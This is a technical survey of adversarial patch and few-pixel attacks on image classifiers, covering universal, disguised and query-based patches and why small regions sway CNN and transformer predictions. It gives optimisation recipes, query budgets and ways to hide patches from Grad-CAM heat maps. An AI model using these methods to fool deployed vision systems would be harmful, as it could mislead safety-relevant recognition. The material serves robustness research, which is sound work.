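Here ŷ is the target label, and A transforms patch p by t, for example by rotating and shrinking it, then pastes it onto image x at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Averaging over images keeps the patch from relying on a particular background.

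Backpropagation still works when the patch is rotated or shrunk, because each pixel of the pasted region is a weighted average of a few patch pixels. The gradient flows back to those patch pixels with the same weights.

Because of the logarithm, the optimisation gives the most weight to placements where the patch does worst. A placement where the target class has a probability of 90% has a log-probability of −0.11, and one where it has a probability of 1% has −4.6, a shortfall 44 times as large. This objective differs slightly from maximising the fooling rate, which counts a near miss and a complete failure alike.

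An attacker can also optimise a patch for the worst-case position instead of the average. At each step, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, search near the patch's current position for the place where it is least effective, then improve it there. They search up to 10 pixels away at intervals of 5. Checking every position would take too long, so they search along each axis separately and combine the two results.

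### How large a universal patch has to be

In *Code from Adversarial Patch*, the released program behind the 2017 patches, Brown, Mané and colleagues start from a plain grey patch and take 500 steps per network. Each random draw rotates the round patch by up to 22.5 degrees either way and scales its diameter to between 10% and 100% of the image width. According to a comment in the code, this wide range of sizes worked well in practice.

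Progress is uneven because the patch's sizes and positions change at every step. For a ResNet-50, the average of −log Pr(ŷ) fell from 15.8 at the start to 2.5 by step 300, then rose to 5.6 at step 350. Even a good patch can produce a high value when it is small and the image is busy.

In their paper, Brown and colleagues compared four kinds of patch, all aimed at the label "toaster":

- a patch made for a single network and tested on that network;
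- a patch made jointly for five networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), with success averaged over the five;
- a patch made on four of these and tested on the fifth;
- an ordinary photograph of a toaster, the control that did far worse than the optimised patches.

Each rate comes from 400 images with the patch at random locations. The paper shows the rates only as curves, but the released program includes a few sample runs with patches whose diameter is half the image width, which is about 20% of the image's area:

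| Patch | Network tested | "Toaster" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Made for Xception | Xception | 15 of 16 images |
| Made for the four other networks | VGG19 | 14 of 16 images |
| Photograph of a toaster | Inception v3 | 1 of 16 images |

These results are demonstrations more than measurements. With 16 images, the difference between 15 and 14 means nothing, and the three rows come from three different networks. The program also tests the patches on images from the same small collection it uses to make them. That collection stands in for ImageNet, whose licence did not allow its images to be distributed with the code. Still, the gap between the photograph and the other two is too large to be chance.

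Karmon and colleagues read the 2017 results as showing that a patch made with access to the network must cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions.

A patch can be smaller if it has to withstand less. The patches from UvA DL Notebooks must work on any image and at any position, but always at the same size and the right way up. The table gives their target success rates on a ResNet34, measured at four random positions on each of about 5,000 ImageNet images:

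| Target | 32×32 pixels (2.0% of the image) | 48×48 (4.6%) | 64×64 (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |

Under these conditions, a patch covering less than 5% of the image reaches a fooling rate of about 90% for most targets. Nine tenths of the tutorial's images were available for making the patches, which could inflate the rates. But the tutorial reports that patches generally did as well on held-out images, probably because a small patch has too few pixels to memorise thousands of images. The remaining difference from Brown and colleagues' 10% could come from rotation and scaling, the choice of networks, or the number of steps.

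### Valid colours and easy targets

Karmon and colleagues made universal patches for Inception v3 that covered 2% of the image. These patches made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts when pixel values had to be valid, and in 89% without that restriction. The first figure is close to the Amsterdam tutorial's results for its better targets at the same patch size.

The unrestricted patches also worked nearly everywhere in the image. On average over the 14 labels and 100 images, the network gave the target label at least 90% probability at 83% of patch positions, and the original label was no longer the top prediction at 97%.

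Allowing a wider range of pixel values can only help a perfect search, since every valid patch is still available to it. In the worked update, clipping cut pixel C from 1.1 to 1.0. Without clipping, the toaster logit would have reached 5.2 instead of 4.8, and the cat logit would have dropped to 3.1. Over many steps, the useful pixels in a clipped patch reach black or white and can contribute nothing more, while those in an unrestricted patch can keep moving past those limits. A 42×42-pixel patch has few enough values for the limits to matter. They matter most for the 90% criterion, which requires a wide lead over all other classes.

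The choice of target matters even more. Karmon and colleagues report results for 14 targets, each averaged over images from 40 original classes. The baseball patch scores about 93% and the volcano patch about 11%. The paper describes these numbers once as success rates and once as average scores for the target, but the difference is large either way. The researchers suggest that a baseball has mostly local structure, which fits in a small square, whereas a volcano is recognisable by its overall shape. Consistent with this, many of the patches contain miniature features of the target, such as fur or eyes.

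The explanation is plausible, but Karmon and colleagues present it as a guess, and 14 targets are too few to establish it. The tutorial's results don't fit it well, because a toaster and a lipstick are compact objects but were much harder targets than a school bus at 32×32 pixels. Strong colours might help, since the tutorial's small school bus patches were bright yellow and its pineapple patches greenish, but its lipstick patches were also a strong pink. At 64×64 pixels the five targets were within about two points of each other, so the choice of target matters mainly when the patch is small.

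A patch's success rate also depends on the image's original class. On images of academic gowns, the baseball patch reached only 18% and the other 13 were at or near zero. On hatchets, the baseball patch reached 50% and no other patch exceeded 7%.

### Disguised patches

An optimised patch usually looks like a garish, distorted fragment of its target. In 2017, Brown and colleagues already tried to make theirs look like something harmless. One way is to add a limit to the objective:

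|p_i − p_orig,i| < ε for every pixel value i

Here p_orig is the picture that the patch should resemble. In their experiments, they instead subtracted a penalty that grew with the patch's distance from a tie-dye pattern, and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effect but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to match the success of an undisguised patch covering 10%.

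Wang and Wang strictly limit how far a patch can differ from a real picture, such as a logo. They drop two of the 2017 requirements, so their patches are untargeted and each is made for one image. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps, the patches fooled VGG-16 on all tested images and three other convolutional networks on more than 90%. An image counts only if the network still classifies it correctly when the unaltered picture is pasted in the same place, so covering part of the object cannot explain the result.

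The patch size is reported only as 0.3 of the image, which is 9% of the image's area if 0.3 refers to the side length and 30% if it refers to the area. On a sample of 100 images, the patches worked at nearly every position on VGG-16 and at around 80% of positions on the other networks.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to redraw a given picture as a patch. The training balances the target's probability against the patch's likeness to the original picture, measured in both pixels and VGG16 features. For 32×32 patches on a ResNet-50, they report a target success rate of 98% at a position chosen with a heat map, but only 5% at the centre of the image or at random positions. The redrawing network may therefore depend heavily on the position for which it was trained.

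*IAP* takes a different approach and hides the patch in the image itself. It starts from the original pixels at a spot that matters to the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes. The loss combines the usual terms for the target and the true class with a penalty for visible change. The update rule is unusual:

new p = p − step size × (gradient averaged over red, green and blue) × p / sensitivity

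Sensitivity is high in smooth areas, where people notice changes easily, so the method changes those pixels less. Multiplying by p changes a pixel's three colour values in proportion. A pixel with red 0.6, green 0.4 and blue 0.2 might become 0.66, 0.44 and 0.22, which is brighter but has the same hue.

The *IAP* experiments used 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks classified correctly. The target class was "toaster", and the patches were 84×84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The table shows target success on three networks, including Swin-B, a vision transformer that applies attention within local windows. The similarity scores are SSIM values, where 1 means identical, calculated inside the patch area on ResNet-50.

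| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin-B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 99.1% | 100% | 97.9% | 0.01 |
| *LaVAN* | 100% | 93.6% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Ordinary gradient steps, at most 16/255 per value | 97.8% | 96.5% | 70.5% | 0.79 |
| *IAP* | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.94 |

At this size, making the patch hard to see barely lowers its success rate. When the experimenters replaced the update rule with Adam, a standard optimiser that treats each colour value separately, success on Swin-B rose only from 99.4% to 100%, while similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The penalty for visible change seems to contribute little, since setting its weight anywhere from 0 to 13 left success at about 99% and similarity at about 0.94. Most of the concealment must therefore come from the update rule and the choice of position.

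Smaller patches succeed less often. On Swin-B, the success rate was 94.2% for a patch covering 6% of the image, 90.7% at 4% and 72.2% at 2%. Similarity also fell, to 0.64 at 2%, because fewer pixels had to change by larger amounts. More computation recovers some of the loss. At 6%, raising the limit from 1,000 to 3,500 steps increased the success rate from 94.2% to 98.6%, with only a slight drop in similarity.

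People rarely noticed the patches. In one study, 28 participants with a background in machine learning each viewed 20 pairs of a clean and an attacked image. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of the *IAP* pairs, compared with 94.5% of the pairs made with ordinary gradient steps limited to 16/255.

An *IAP* patch blends into the pixels it replaces, so it would stand out on another image. For each image, the attacker needs the network's gradients and about 19 seconds of computation on Swin-B. A patch of the 2017 kind is conspicuous, but it has to be computed only once and can be reused on other images.

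## How patches and few-pixel changes are found without gradients

A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients, but if an online image service returns scores along with its labels, those are enough to measure progress. For a true label y and an attacked image x', the margin is

L(x') = f_y(x') − max over r ≠ y of f_r(x')

where f_r is the score of class r. The margin is the true class's lead over its closest rival, and the label changes once it falls below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a score-based query attack as a search for an image with a negative margin within a fixed number of queries, where a query is one image sent to the network. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take their logarithms, because log p_cat − log p_dog equals the difference between the two logits.

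### Changing one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel per image. They mostly used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, so one pixel was 0.1% of the image. Their search method was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to get better ones. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. An attack on one image with one target label goes as follows:

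1. Draw 400 random candidates and record the target's probability for each.
2. For every candidate, make a "child" by taking a random member of the population and adding half the difference between two others.
3. Replace the candidate with its child if the child gives the target a higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, stopping early if the target passes 50%.

If the three members drawn in step 2 have their pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child's pixel is in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The differences shrink as the population gathers around a good solution, so the search automatically takes smaller steps. A full run takes about 40,000 queries.

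Su and colleagues tested 500 images from each of two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. One version, from the competition website Kaggle, includes blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded images.

| Network | Kaggle version, fooling ratio | Original version, clean-correct success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% |

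The difference in what the two columns count explains little of the gap. VGG16 had an accuracy of 85.5%, so even if the attack changed the label of every misclassified image, it must have flipped at least 57% of the correctly classified Kaggle images to reach 63.5% overall. Most of the gap probably comes from the degraded images, which the networks classify with less confidence. The networks' ranking also changes, with VGG16 the hardest to fool on only one of the two versions.

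On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of 150 images against AlexNet, where one pixel is 0.002% of the input.

The attack is slow, taking an average of 20,000 queries on VGG16 and 12,400 on Network in Network. Trying random pixels in random colours fooled VGG16 on only 15.6% of the Kaggle images, but it is unclear how fair this comparison is, because Su and colleagues mention 100 random tries per image in one place and an equal budget of 80,000 evaluations in another.

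The successful pixels were also easy to see, with an average change of 123 to 145 brightness steps per colour channel on the three networks. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) spread the change over five pixels and needed an average of about 19 steps per channel.

### Random search with shrinking steps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) cuts the number of queries with a simpler method. The attacker may change k pixels anywhere in the image, setting the red, green and blue values of each to either 0 or 1. The attack starts from k random pixels. At each iteration it restores some of them, colours the same number of new ones at random, and queries the network. It keeps the change only if the margin has shrunk.

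The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, it starts by swapping seven or eight at once, drops to four after 50 iterations, and swaps one at a time from iteration 4,000 on. Large swaps explore quickly, but late in the search they would mostly undo earlier gains.

Here are three invented iterations with four changed pixels. The clean image has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for toaster.

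| Iteration | Pixels swapped | Cat | Dog | Toaster | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Keep |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Discard |
| 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.2 | Keep and stop |

The second swap lowers the cat's score, but it lowers the dog's score more, so the attack discards it. The third iteration starts from the pixels kept after the first, and the network then classifies the image as "dog". The attack takes four queries in all.

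Croce and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet validation images of 224×224 pixels, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, a version of VGG16 with extra normalisation layers. They changed 50 pixels in each image, or about 0.1%. The table gives the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so it includes images that the network misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 |
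|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀, a gradient attack | Weights and gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |

On the correctly classified images alone, the results for Sparse-RS were:

| Pixels changed | Network | Clean-correct success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | VGG-16-BN | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
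| 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 | VGG-16-BN | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

The mean query counts are far above the medians because a few images take many queries. A failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, so the 2.4% of attacks that failed on VGG-16-BN with 50 pixels contribute about 240 queries to the mean of 737. The attack needs many more queries when the target label is chosen in advance. With 150 pixels and a random target label, it had a 98.2% success rate on VGG-16-BN but took 9,895 queries on average.

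### Why random guesses can beat gradients

Random search does better than the gradient attack, despite using less information about the model, because a gradient is a poor guide to which 50 pixels to change. Each pixel is either chosen or not, and the attack changes the chosen ones by a large amount, whereas the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Suppose the gradient predicts that turning a grey pixel white will lower the margin by 1.5, but the effect levels off and the real drop is 0.2. A gradient attack may use one of its 50 pixels on that change. Random search measures the result of the full change, including any interaction with the other 49 pixels, and discards the swap if it doesn't help. The gradient attack PGD measures robustness accurately when every pixel may change slightly. Croce and colleagues likewise blame the discrete set of allowed changes for the failure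 of its few-pixel version, PGD₀.

The usual way to estimate the gradient from scores is to nudge the image in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two scores. This takes two queries and gives the slope in only one direction, while the full gradient of a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 components.

Croce and colleagues also calculated how long random search should take in a simple case, a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. The attacker wants k inputs that are all among the m most useful, and swaps one per query. If i of the k are already good, a swap adds another good one when it removes a bad input, with probability (k − i)/k, and brings in a good one, with probability (m − i)/(d − k). The expected wait is 1 divided by the product of these, and adding up the waits gives

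expected queries = (d − k) × k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), for i from 0 to k − 1

For d = 150,528 and k = 150, finding 150 inputs that are all in the most useful tenth takes about 8,400 queries, while measuring every weight separately would take about 150,000. This helps explain why the search can take relatively few queries, but it doesn't predict the actual counts for real networks because they aren't linear.

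Gradient-free attacks do not always outperform gradient-based ones. When the attacker could change 150 separate colour values instead of whole pixels and had to produce a chosen label, the best white-box attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on ResNet-50, compared with 80.0% for the gradient-free attack.

### From scattered pixels to a patch

A patch can be applied as a sticker, unlike fifty scattered pixels. *Sparse-RS* includes a version for patches, called Patch-RS. It starts with a black square and covers it with 1,000 small squares in random colours and positions. It then repaints random squares inside the patch, and in untargeted attacks it tries a new position for the patch on every fifth iteration. The repainted squares and the moves both get smaller over time. Near the end, each repainting changes one colour channel of one pixel.

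The white-box attacks in this table use gradients to make patches of the same size for the same networks.

| Patch | Goal | VGG, scores only | VGG, white-box | ResNet, scores only | ResNet, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 (0.8% of the image) | Any wrong label | 87.8% | 98.3% | 79.5% | 82.2% |
| 40×40 (3.2%) | Random target | 72.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% | 94.8% |
| 50×50 (5.0%), universal | Random target | 70.8% | 99.6% | 30.4% | 94.9% |

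Attacks that use gradients outperform those that don't in every comparison here. Once the patch's position is fixed, each of its values can vary continuously between 0 and 1, which suits gradient methods. Gradients help most with targeted attacks, perhaps because few random changes shift the scores towards one particular label out of 1,000.

The first two rows are for image-specific patches on 500 images. The 20×20 patches took an average of 2,160 queries on VGG (median 429) and 2,808 on ResNet (median 438). The targeted 40×40 patches had a limit of 50,000 queries and took an average of 22,912 on VGG and 30,290 on ResNet.

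The universal patches need many more queries because the attack tests each change on 30 images. It runs for 100,000 iterations, or 3 million queries, and draws new images and positions every 10,000 iterations to keep the patch from fitting one batch. The rates are target success rates on 500 images at 100 random positions each, averaged over ten targets. The ResNet rate varied by about 8 points between runs, but patches made on a surrogate still did far worse, with at most 3.3% on either network.

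### Textures and camouflage

Another way to save queries is to start from patterns that already resemble the target class. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used a VGG19 to extract 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from training images. For each attacked image, they used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely, to train a small network to choose a texture, a piece of that texture and a place to paste it. The reward rose as the target class's probability rose or, in an untargeted attack, as the true class's probability fell. If one piece didn't fool the classifier, the attack added another.

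An attack using up to eight pieces, each covering 2% of the image, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 validation images from 72.8% to 0.3%. It covered 3.1% of the image on average and took 983 queries. Grey rectangles were about as effective but covered 6.6% of the image and took 9,659 queries.

Targeted attacks depended much more on the texture. Textured pieces that each covered 4% of the image gave a target success rate of 99.7% and covered 10% of the image on average, while plain coloured rectangles reached 25.9% and covered 18.5%. A plain rectangle can hide evidence for the true class, but it adds little evidence for another one. Increasing the piece size from 4% to 10% reduced the number of queries from 8,643 to 3,747 but raised the total area covered to 15.4%.

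These rates are for several patches per image. When Croce and colleagues allowed the same method only one 20×20 patch, it fooled ResNet on 49.0% of images and VGG on 46.1%. In targeted attacks with one 40×40 patch, it succeeded on 6.0% of images for ResNet and 5.1% for VGG. A fixed set of textures evidently works better when the attacker can place several of them on an image.

*CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) describes a patch designed to blend into the image. The patch is made of 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles, each defined by seven numbers that set its position, radius, colour and transparency. The search therefore adjusts 700 numbers instead of the 4,800 colour values of a 40×40 patch. It changes them slightly at random and keeps changes that improve the result. Once the network gives a wrong label, the search tries to match the patch as closely as possible to the part of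 the image it covers while keeping that label.

The position search sometimes accepts a position with a higher loss, which helps it escape local minima. It accepts a move at iteration n that raises the loss by d with probability exp(−d × n / 300). For d = 0.5, that is 61% at iteration 300 and 0.7% at iteration 3,000.

Williams and Li compared the three methods using one 40×40 patch per image and 10,000 queries. The clean-correct success rates, on 1,000 images per network, were:

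| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 90.3% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Patch-RS | 93.2% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| PatchAttack | 52.9% | 61.0% | 61.9% |

The difference between CamoPatch and Patch-RS on VGG-16 was not statistically significant. CamoPatch's patches were much closer to the pixels they covered, with distances of 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for Patch-RS. But CamoPatch is slow, taking about 440 seconds per image on VGG-16.

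### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests cast doubt on CamoPatch's lead in success rate. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, reran Patch-RS with a limit of 10,000 queries. With a single patch covering 2% of the image, the attack succeeded on 92.4% of images on ResNet-50 and 94.3% on ViT-B/16, after averages of 1,557 and 2,915 queries. Williams and Li measured much lower rates for the same method with a larger patch. The two tests must have used different network weights, images or settings, and any of these could affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack.

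Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, returned to differential evolution to choose the number, shape, position and content of several irregular patches together. A second search then refines the content. In the 2026 rerun, IMPACT reached 95.8% on ResNet-50 after an average of 839 queries. It needed about half as many queries as Patch-RS but far more computation (22.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.8).

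STROKE draws thin coloured rectangles, typically 24×2 pixels, across the image. For each rectangle, it tries 25 random candidates and keeps the best. Later it replaces earlier rectangles with better ones. With rectangles covering a nominal 2% of the image, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images after an average of 796 queries, in 0.2 seconds per image. It fooled VGG16 on all 500 images after an average of 176 queries.

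These rates are hard to compare with the others because STROKE's 2% area limit is an average over a batch of images. Images that have already been fooled still count toward that average. If nine images in ten were fooled with 0.5% covered, the attack could keep adding strokes to the tenth until they covered 15.5% of it, unless it reached its limit on the number of strokes first. Patch-RS has to stay within 2% on every image, so some of STROKE's advantage may come from covering more of the difficult ones.

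## Why a small region can outweigh the rest of the image

A patch covering 2% or even 0.5% of an image can be enough to change the predicted label, partly because many networks add up evidence from across the image, and one small area can contribute far more than its share of the total.

### Adding up evidence over a grid

ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid of cells, each with 2,048 feature values. It averages each feature over the 49 cells and computes every logit as a weighted sum of the averages. Weighting the features within each cell first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, so a class logit is the mean of 49 local contributions, plus a constant:

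```
logit of class c   = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_49) / 49 + constant
s_j                = sum over features k of
                     (weight of k for class c) × (activation of k in cell j)
```

Suppose a dog fills 20 cells, each contributing 4 to "dog", and the other cells contribute nothing. Ignoring the constant, the dog logit is 80/49, or 1.63. A patch elsewhere in the image affects four cells. If each of them contributes 20 to "toaster", the toaster logit is also 80/49. If each contributes more than 20, the network predicts "toaster", even though all 20 dog cells are intact. If the patch covers four of the dog's cells instead, the dog's total falls to 64, and each patch cell needs to contribute only a little over 16.

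A small patch can outweigh the rest of the image because activations have no fixed upper limit. The network sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged. Valid pixel values limit what a patch can produce, but an optimiser can get much closer to that limit than an ordinary photograph does. If the network capped every contribution at 10, four cells could add at most 40, and the network would predict "dog". Some defences cap contributions in this way.

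Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash measured how real patches affect this sum in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018). They used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the evidence for a class. Grad-CAM weights each feature by the average gradient of the class logit, adds up the weighted activations in each cell and sets negative totals to zero. In a network that averages its last grid and then applies one layer of weights, the heat map shows the positive local contributions, up to a constant factor.

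One experiment on ResNet-34 used patches that were each made for one image and a random target label. Each patch covered 64×64 pixels in the corner of a 224×224 image, which is 8.2% of the area and four of the heatmap's 49 cells. The patches succeeded on 100.0% of 5,000 validation images. On average, 61.9% of the heat for the target label was inside the patch, so a cell under the patch had about 18 times as much heat as a cell elsewhere.

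### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a cell is the set of image pixels that can affect its value. Each layer widens it by (filter width − 1) × (distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs). A receptive field is 212 pixels wide by the end of VGG16's convolutional part, and more than 400 in ResNet-50. In principle, any pixel can therefore affect any of ResNet-50's 49 cells.

Some pixels influence an output more than others. With two layers of three-wide filters along a single row, five pixels can affect one output. The middle pixel reaches it by three routes, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. In two dimensions, the middle pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one. A patch therefore usually has the strongest effect on the feature-map cells at its own position and a weaker effect on those further away.

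An attacker can exploit a patch's influence on distant cells. Subramanya and colleagues penalised high heatmap values inside the patch area and optimised the patch again. On ResNet-34, the patch's share of the heat fell from 61.9% to 8.2%, no more than it would have in an evenly spread map, and the target success rate was still 90.3%. Only the patch pixels had changed, so they must have created evidence for the target in cells well outside the patch. The example with four cells is therefore a simplification, because a patch's effect can spread over much of the grid.

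VGG passes all 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values of its last grid to a fully connected layer without averaging them. This layer has a separate weight for every value, so the same feature can have a larger effect in one cell than in another. If the weight is 0.5 in the top left cell and 0.1 in the centre, an activation of 40 adds 20 in the top left and 4 in the centre. In ResNet-50, moving an activation to another cell leaves the average unchanged. VGG also has two more layers after this one and sets negative values to zero between layers, so its logits are not a plain sum of local contributions.

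### Is the patch simply the most striking object?

The arithmetic explains how a patch can outweigh the rest of the image, but not why networks learn features that respond so strongly to it. Brown and colleagues suggested a reason in 2017. An image may contain several objects, but only one label is counted as correct in training, so the network has to learn to detect the most "salient" item. A patch would exploit this by being much more salient than anything in the real world. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that an optimised patch is more effective than a photograph of a real toaster at making classifiers predict "toaster".

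Karmon and colleagues used gradients to dispute the idea in 2018. They took images that Inception v3 misclassified because of a patch and repaired them by changing pixels anywhere in the image. In one version, gradient steps raised the score of the original class until the network predicted it again. In the other, they lowered the score of the target class. The researchers then summed the absolute changes to map where the repair had taken place.

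Karmon and colleagues reasoned that if the patch dominated the network's decision, the repair should be concentrated there. In some images much of it was, but for a sports car that a patch had turned into an "iPod" with 98% probability, the steps strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch. They then repeated the repair for 14 universal patches of each kind on 100 images, with the patch in the bottom right corner. For each repair, they found the most active 42×42 window, the size of the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch.

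| Patch values | Repair | Overlap, by largest single change | Overlap, by total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted | Away from the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixels | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixels | Away from the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random in a 299×299 image would overlap the patch about 2.7% of the time. Most results are well below 2.7%, and the two highest are about twice that.

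These results show that a gradient map is a poor way to find a patch. They are weaker evidence against the salience hypothesis, because a gradient measures the effect of a small further change, not how much a region already contributes. In the pooling example, each cell's value has a weight of 1/49 in the logit, whether that value is 4 or 20. Adding one unit of dog evidence in any cell therefore helps the repair as much as removing one unit of toaster evidence under the patch. Since 45 cells are outside the patch and only four are under it, most of the repair could be outside even if the patch supplied all the evidence for "toaster".

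Grad-CAM takes the size of the activations into account, and its heatmap usually highlights the patch. On VGG19-BN, Subramanya and colleagues found that an average of 76.3% of the heat for the target label fell inside an ordinary targeted patch across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a target success rate of 99.98%. When they optimised the patch to avoid detection by Grad-CAM, the share of heat inside it fell to 6.8% and the success rate fell to 77.9%.

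An ordinary patch tends to supply most of the visible evidence, but it doesn't have to. Grad-CAM barely highlighted some patches even when they were made without a penalty. Subramanya and colleagues made universal patches for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a smaller image collection, on a network whose training included guidance on where the evidence should be. The ordinary "bus" patch had a target success rate of 92.6% with 0.0% of the Grad-CAM heat inside it, and the "plant" patch had a rate of 98.7% with 1.1% of the heat.

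The part of the hypothesis about training with one correct label remains a conjecture. Testing it would require training the same architecture on the same photographs, once with a single label and once with all the objects labelled. The PASCAL VOC result counts slightly against it, because those images can have several labels and image-specific patches still reached their target 94.3% of the time. But networks for PASCAL VOC usually start from weights learned on ImageNet, so they may retain the effects of single-label training. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) still attributes the success of patches to networks giving too much priority to salient local features.

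### ResNets and transformers trained alike

Vision transformers combine information differently from ResNets, so comparing the two under the same attack can show how much the architecture matters. Gu and colleagues did this with DeiT, a family of vision transformers designed to train well on ImageNet alone. Published models often differ in training as well as architecture, so the researchers trained ResNet50 and ResNet18 with DeiT's recipe. The resulting pairs had similar clean accuracy. ResNet50 reached 78.8% and DeiT-small, which is similar in size, reached 79.9%.

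In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, a ResNet18 with weight standardisation, which rescales the weights during training, had a patch fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the activations, raised the rate to 71.1% with almost the same accuracy on clean images. A 20-point difference between two published networks could therefore come from details like normalisation alone.

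In the main experiment, each patch filled one of the 196 squares into which DeiT divides an image, an area of 16×16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. Each patch was untargeted and optimized for a single image over up to 10,000 gradient steps. For comparison, Gu and colleagues applied 15 types of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares. The success rates cover only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly before any patch or corruption was added.

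| Change | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial square | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial squares | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 adversarial squares | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 32 corrupted squares | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted squares | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

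DeiT was much easier to fool with an optimised patch but harder to disturb with natural damage. The adversarial rates are averages over 19,600 attacked images, which may be only 100 different photographs, each attacked at 196 positions. Even then, a gap of 31 points would be too large to be due to chance.

The gap also appeared in other versions of the attack. With a random target label, a patch filling one square fooled ResNet50 on 7.4% of images and DeiT-small on 24.9%. Successful attacks took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet50. When the patch covered parts of several squares instead of filling one, its fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above the rate on ResNet50.

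ResNet18 was much easier to fool with a patch near the centre of the image, whereas DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable everywhere. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually central, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test with objects in the corners. ResNet18's most vulnerable area stayed in the centre, so the effect comes from the network. They suggest that central pixels affect more of its neurons. This is a conjecture, but it fits how receptive fields work, because a pixel near the edge has fewer neurons around it to influence. In DeiT, every square of the image can interact with every other square, wherever it is.

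Shifting a finished patch by one pixel made it nearly useless on all the networks. Shifting it 16 pixels sideways or down, so that it exactly filled a neighbouring square, gave success rates of 28–29% on DeiT-tiny and about 8% on DeiT-small, but less than 0.5% on the ResNets. Gu and colleagues call these shifted patches highly effective, though they did much worse than at their original positions, possibly because a transformer adds a position code to each square.

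### How a patch draws attention

Gu and colleagues explain these results by self-attention. A vision transformer turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token from which it computes the logits at the end. In each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

weight of j for i = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / (exp(q_i · k_1 / √d) + … + exp(q_i · k_n / √d))

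Here d is the length of the key. Token i's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Since the weights add up to 1, a token that gets more weight leaves less for the others.

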